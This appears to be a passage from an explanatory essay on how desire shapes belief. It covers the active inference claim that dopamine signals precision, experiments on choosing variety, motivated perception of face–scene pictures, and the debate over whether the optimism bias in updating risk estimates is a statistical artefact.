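Precision, written γ (gamma), represents the agent's confidence that its plans will lead to what it wants. The student's two revision plans had divergences of 0.311 for algebra only and 0.276 for both topics. She picks the better plan with probability 0.51 if her precision is 1, and 0.97 if it is 100.

The theory's proponents think that dopamine signals precision. An agent has to estimate its precision from its prospects, using

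γ = α / (1 − V),

where V is the average value of its plans and α (alpha) is its starting level of confidence. V is never above zero, because a divergence is never negative. If α is 8, precision is 2 when V is −3, and 8 when V is 0. Precision therefore rises whenever the agent's prospects improve, as a reward signal would.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested the idea on 24 people with a waiting game. In each round, players received a small offer, averaging 12 or 32 pence, and could accept it or wait. If they waited, the offer might rise to 80 pence or vanish, and the risk of losing it grew with time. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains most dopamine neurons followed the model's estimate of precision. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, neither had a significant effect there. Precision still had a significant effect in the ventral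 tegmental area, but only a trend in the neighbouring substantia nigra.

The standard alternative is that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. An offer of 80 pence is better than expected and a withdrawn offer is worse, so both theories predict a rise after the offer and a fall after the withdrawal. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reply that prediction errors serve learning, and that their participants had nothing left to learn after an hour of practice. This reply is weak, because dopamine neurons in well-trained monkeys still respond to juice when its delivery was uncertain. The extra analysis also controlled for expected value but not for the prediction error itself.

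Recordings from single neurons are consistent with both ideas. *Human substantia nigra neurons encode decision outcome* reports that neurons in this area responded to the outcome of a decision, and that their firing also changed with uncertainty about how to classify a sound. Brain scans in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* suggest that the midbrain also helps people favour their own estimates of a card's colour over someone's advice. That result concerns the reliability of a source of information, so it fits the precision theory better than the idea that the midbrain signals only reward.

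Even if dopamine signals precision, that is not evidence that belief and preference are the same thing, because the agent needs both a predicted distribution and a preferred one to calculate precision.

Precision could still distort belief. In the model, how likely an agent is to choose a plan depends on the state it is in, so it can also infer its state from its confidence in the plan. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' equations omit the constant that would make the plans' probabilities sum to one in each state, so this inference multiplies the belief in each state by exp(γQ). The result is a tilted belief with λ = 1/γ. If the student's plan has a value of −0.1 when she is well prepared and −0.6 when she isn't, her belief that she is well prepared rises from 0.3 to 0.41 at a precision of 1, and to 0.76 at a precision of 4. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention such over-optimistic beliefs as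 a possible effect of too much dopamine. The waiting game couldn't test this, because participants always knew whether they still had an offer.

### Choices that keep options open

People who minimise divergence should also somewhat prefer uncertain outcomes, because of the entropy term that led the traveller to choose a lottery between two holidays. In the waiting game, a model with the entropy term explained 81% of the variance in choices, compared with 78% for a model with expected utility alone.

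Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested this more directly in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Twenty hungry people chose between two sets of one to four snacks, knowing they might receive one snack at random from the set they chose. Four equally likely snacks have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a single snack has none. Someone who minimises divergence should therefore choose the set of four unless her preference distribution gives the single snack more than four times the probability of each of the others.

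In trials where the divergence model predicted a clear preference for one set and expected utility did not, people chose the predicted set 75% of the time. Fourteen people significantly favoured variety, but three significantly avoided it, which the theory can't explain. The divergence model fitted 15 of the 20 people better. One person accounted for about two thirds of its total advantage, although the researchers' main comparison used a method that limits the influence of such cases.

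A reward theorist could say that people find variety pleasant or get a bonus for novelty. To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with coloured squares, and 19 people still tended to choose the set with more colours. This rules out appetite as the reason, but not a liking for variety or for a fuller screen. The researchers accept that a utility model with an added bonus could fit their data, but argue that the preference follows necessarily from their theory, without an added term. Sumiya and Katahira (2020) report a contrasting experiment in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*. They propose that surprise makes an outcome less valuable, which should make people avoid risk when outcomes often surprise them.

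The snack experiment also did not test the theory's oddest prediction, that someone will give up a favourite for a lottery that matches her preferences, because the researchers used only snacks from the middle of each person's ranking. And a taste for variety does not imply any false belief.

### Seeing what one wants to see

A 2019 brain-imaging experiment gave 30 people a financial stake in what they saw. They viewed pictures that blended a face with a scene and judged which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on which would be stronger. Participants won 40 cents if the teammate was right or the opponent was wrong, and lost 40 cents otherwise. They also earned 10 cents for each correct judgment. The bets paid out according to the actual picture, so participants had nothing to gain from a biased answer.

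People were biased towards the answer they wanted, and those with the strongest bias earned the least. When an opponent bet on a face, people became less likely to report seeing one, so reading the word "face" can't explain the bias.

The experimenters used a drift-diffusion model to ask where the bias arose, as Strueder and Park did for predictions. A wish could give the wanted answer a head start, so that it needs less evidence, or it could make evidence for that answer build up faster. A head start adds a fixed amount, whereas the effect of faster build-up grows the longer the person looks. Caplin and Leahy's two models differ in a similar way, with people distorting their final belief in one and each new piece of evidence in the other.

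The best model included both a head start for the wanted answer and faster build-up of evidence for it, though it fitted only slightly better than a model with faster build-up alone. In people with a larger head start, nucleus accumbens activity differed more between trials where they gave the wanted answer and trials where they didn't, and this activity began before the picture appeared. People whose evidence built up faster for the wanted answer showed a larger bias in the visual areas that respond differently to faces and scenes. On average, wanting to see a scene made activity in those areas look more like the response to a scene, but this effect came entirely from the half of participants whose answers were more biased.

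These results suggest that a desire can affect both a person's readiness to answer and the evidence she answers from. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, which reports four experiments published in 2026, disputes the effect on evidence. The experiments separated bias in responses from bias in perception and took account of where people looked and attended. Motivation changed people's responses and their gaze, and gaze explained the differences in what they perceived. Someone who hopes for a face may look longer at the parts of the picture that contain one, which would make her visual areas respond more strongly to faces.

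If so, desire influences belief by affecting which evidence a person looks for, much as Byrnes proposed for memory. The person still sees accurately whatever she looks at, but her sample of the evidence is one-sided.

### Good news, bad news and a statistical artefact

Other research concerns beliefs about the future. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people in a scanner to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for similar people, and they later estimated their own risk again. They closed about 72% of the gap when the average was lower than their first estimate, but only about 33% when it was higher. They remembered good and bad news equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

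Several frontal areas became more active the better the news was. The right inferior frontal gyrus became less active the worse the news was, and this relationship was weaker in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. In Garrett, Sharot and colleagues' *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (2014), depressed patients updated their beliefs without this optimistic bias, and their brain activity tracked errors strongly for both good and bad news.

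Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, then tried to change the bias by giving people L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. As Shah (2012) explains in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, the drug made people more optimistic, and the researchers proposed that it weakened their response to bad news. That proposal fits the prediction-error theory, because dopamine neurons signal bad news by briefly firing less, and extra dopamine could hide these dips. It fits the tilted belief less well, because a tilt that grows with dopamine should make people more hopeful after good news too.

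In 2016 Punit Shah, who had written that commentary, joined Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and others in arguing that the whole asymmetry could be a statistical artefact, because experimenters can mistake good news for bad. For example, a healthy woman might think that the average risk of an illness is 30% and have habits that halve her odds. By Bayes' rule, she puts her own risk at 18%. The experimenter tells her that the average is 20% and records this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But it is good news for her, since she had thought the average was 30%, and she correctly lowers her own risk to 11%. To the experimenter, she seems to have lowered her estimate after bad news, when she should have raised it.

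If many people have reason to place their own risk below the average, many cases like hers will fall in the bad-news group and make its average response look small. Labelling the cases correctly doesn't completely remove the problem. A woman with the same habits who had thought the average was 10% would raise her estimate of her own risk from about 5% to about 11%. That is a change of 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the first woman, even though both follow Bayes' rule and both were wrong about the average by ten points.

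Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments when they compared people with a Bayesian standard. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot had already found that prior beliefs could account for the asymmetry in updating when people estimated risks for the population. When people estimated their own risks, however, the asymmetry remained under several definitions of good news. Garrett and Sharot replied to Shah and colleagues in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), reporting that the bias also appears for positive events and that people follow Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad.

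Neutral events offer another test, because desire couldn't cause an asymmetry in how people update their beliefs about them. Burton and colleagues reported such an asymmetry in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failure to replicate it. This helps defenders of the bias, though it can't show that every earlier experiment measured the bias correctly.

The brain data don't settle the dispute, because the 2011 analysis sorted the scans by the same "good news" and "bad news" labels. If some "bad news" was really good news, the recorded error would poorly predict both brain activity and belief. Optimists may more often place their own risk below the average, so mislabelling could weaken the apparent tracking of bad news most in them. Depressed patients might show less of the problem because they place their risk below the average less often. Scans could help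 if researchers also asked each person to estimate the average risk, then compared brain activity with the change in belief that Bayes' rule requires.

### Where preference pulls on belief

A model in which a preference distribution and a belief distribution are separate but one influences the other can accommodate these results, but giving that influence a single strength is too simple. The slot-machine players made biased choices even though their beliefs were apparently accurate, while the people judging pictures gave biased answers partly because of where they looked. A modeller therefore has to specify whether desire affects the search for evidence, the belief, the report or the choice.

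A picture might support "face" with probability 0.5 for someone who looks at all of it evenly. If she hopes for a face, she looks more at the facial features, and her belief rises to 0.55. She is also more willing to give the answer she hopes for, which multiplies her odds of answering "face" by 1.5, so she gives that answer 65% of the time. A model that attributes the whole bias to her belief could fit her answers by multiplying the original odds by 1.83, but it would wrongly put her belief at 0.65. It would also predict that she still answers "face" 65% of the time if an experimenter made her look at the whole picture evenly, when the rate should fall to 60%.

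In the model, beliefs must also influence preferences to account for the slot-machine players, so not every gap between choices and expected utility comes from distorted beliefs.

Dopamine might set how strongly preferences influence beliefs, and an experiment with L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, could test this. Before receiving any news, participants would state the probability of an outcome they want and how much they would pay to have it for certain. If precision strengthens the influence of preferences on beliefs, L-DOPA should raise the stated probability at once, even if the price stays the same. If the drug only weakens learning from bad news, the stated probability should not change until bad news arrives.
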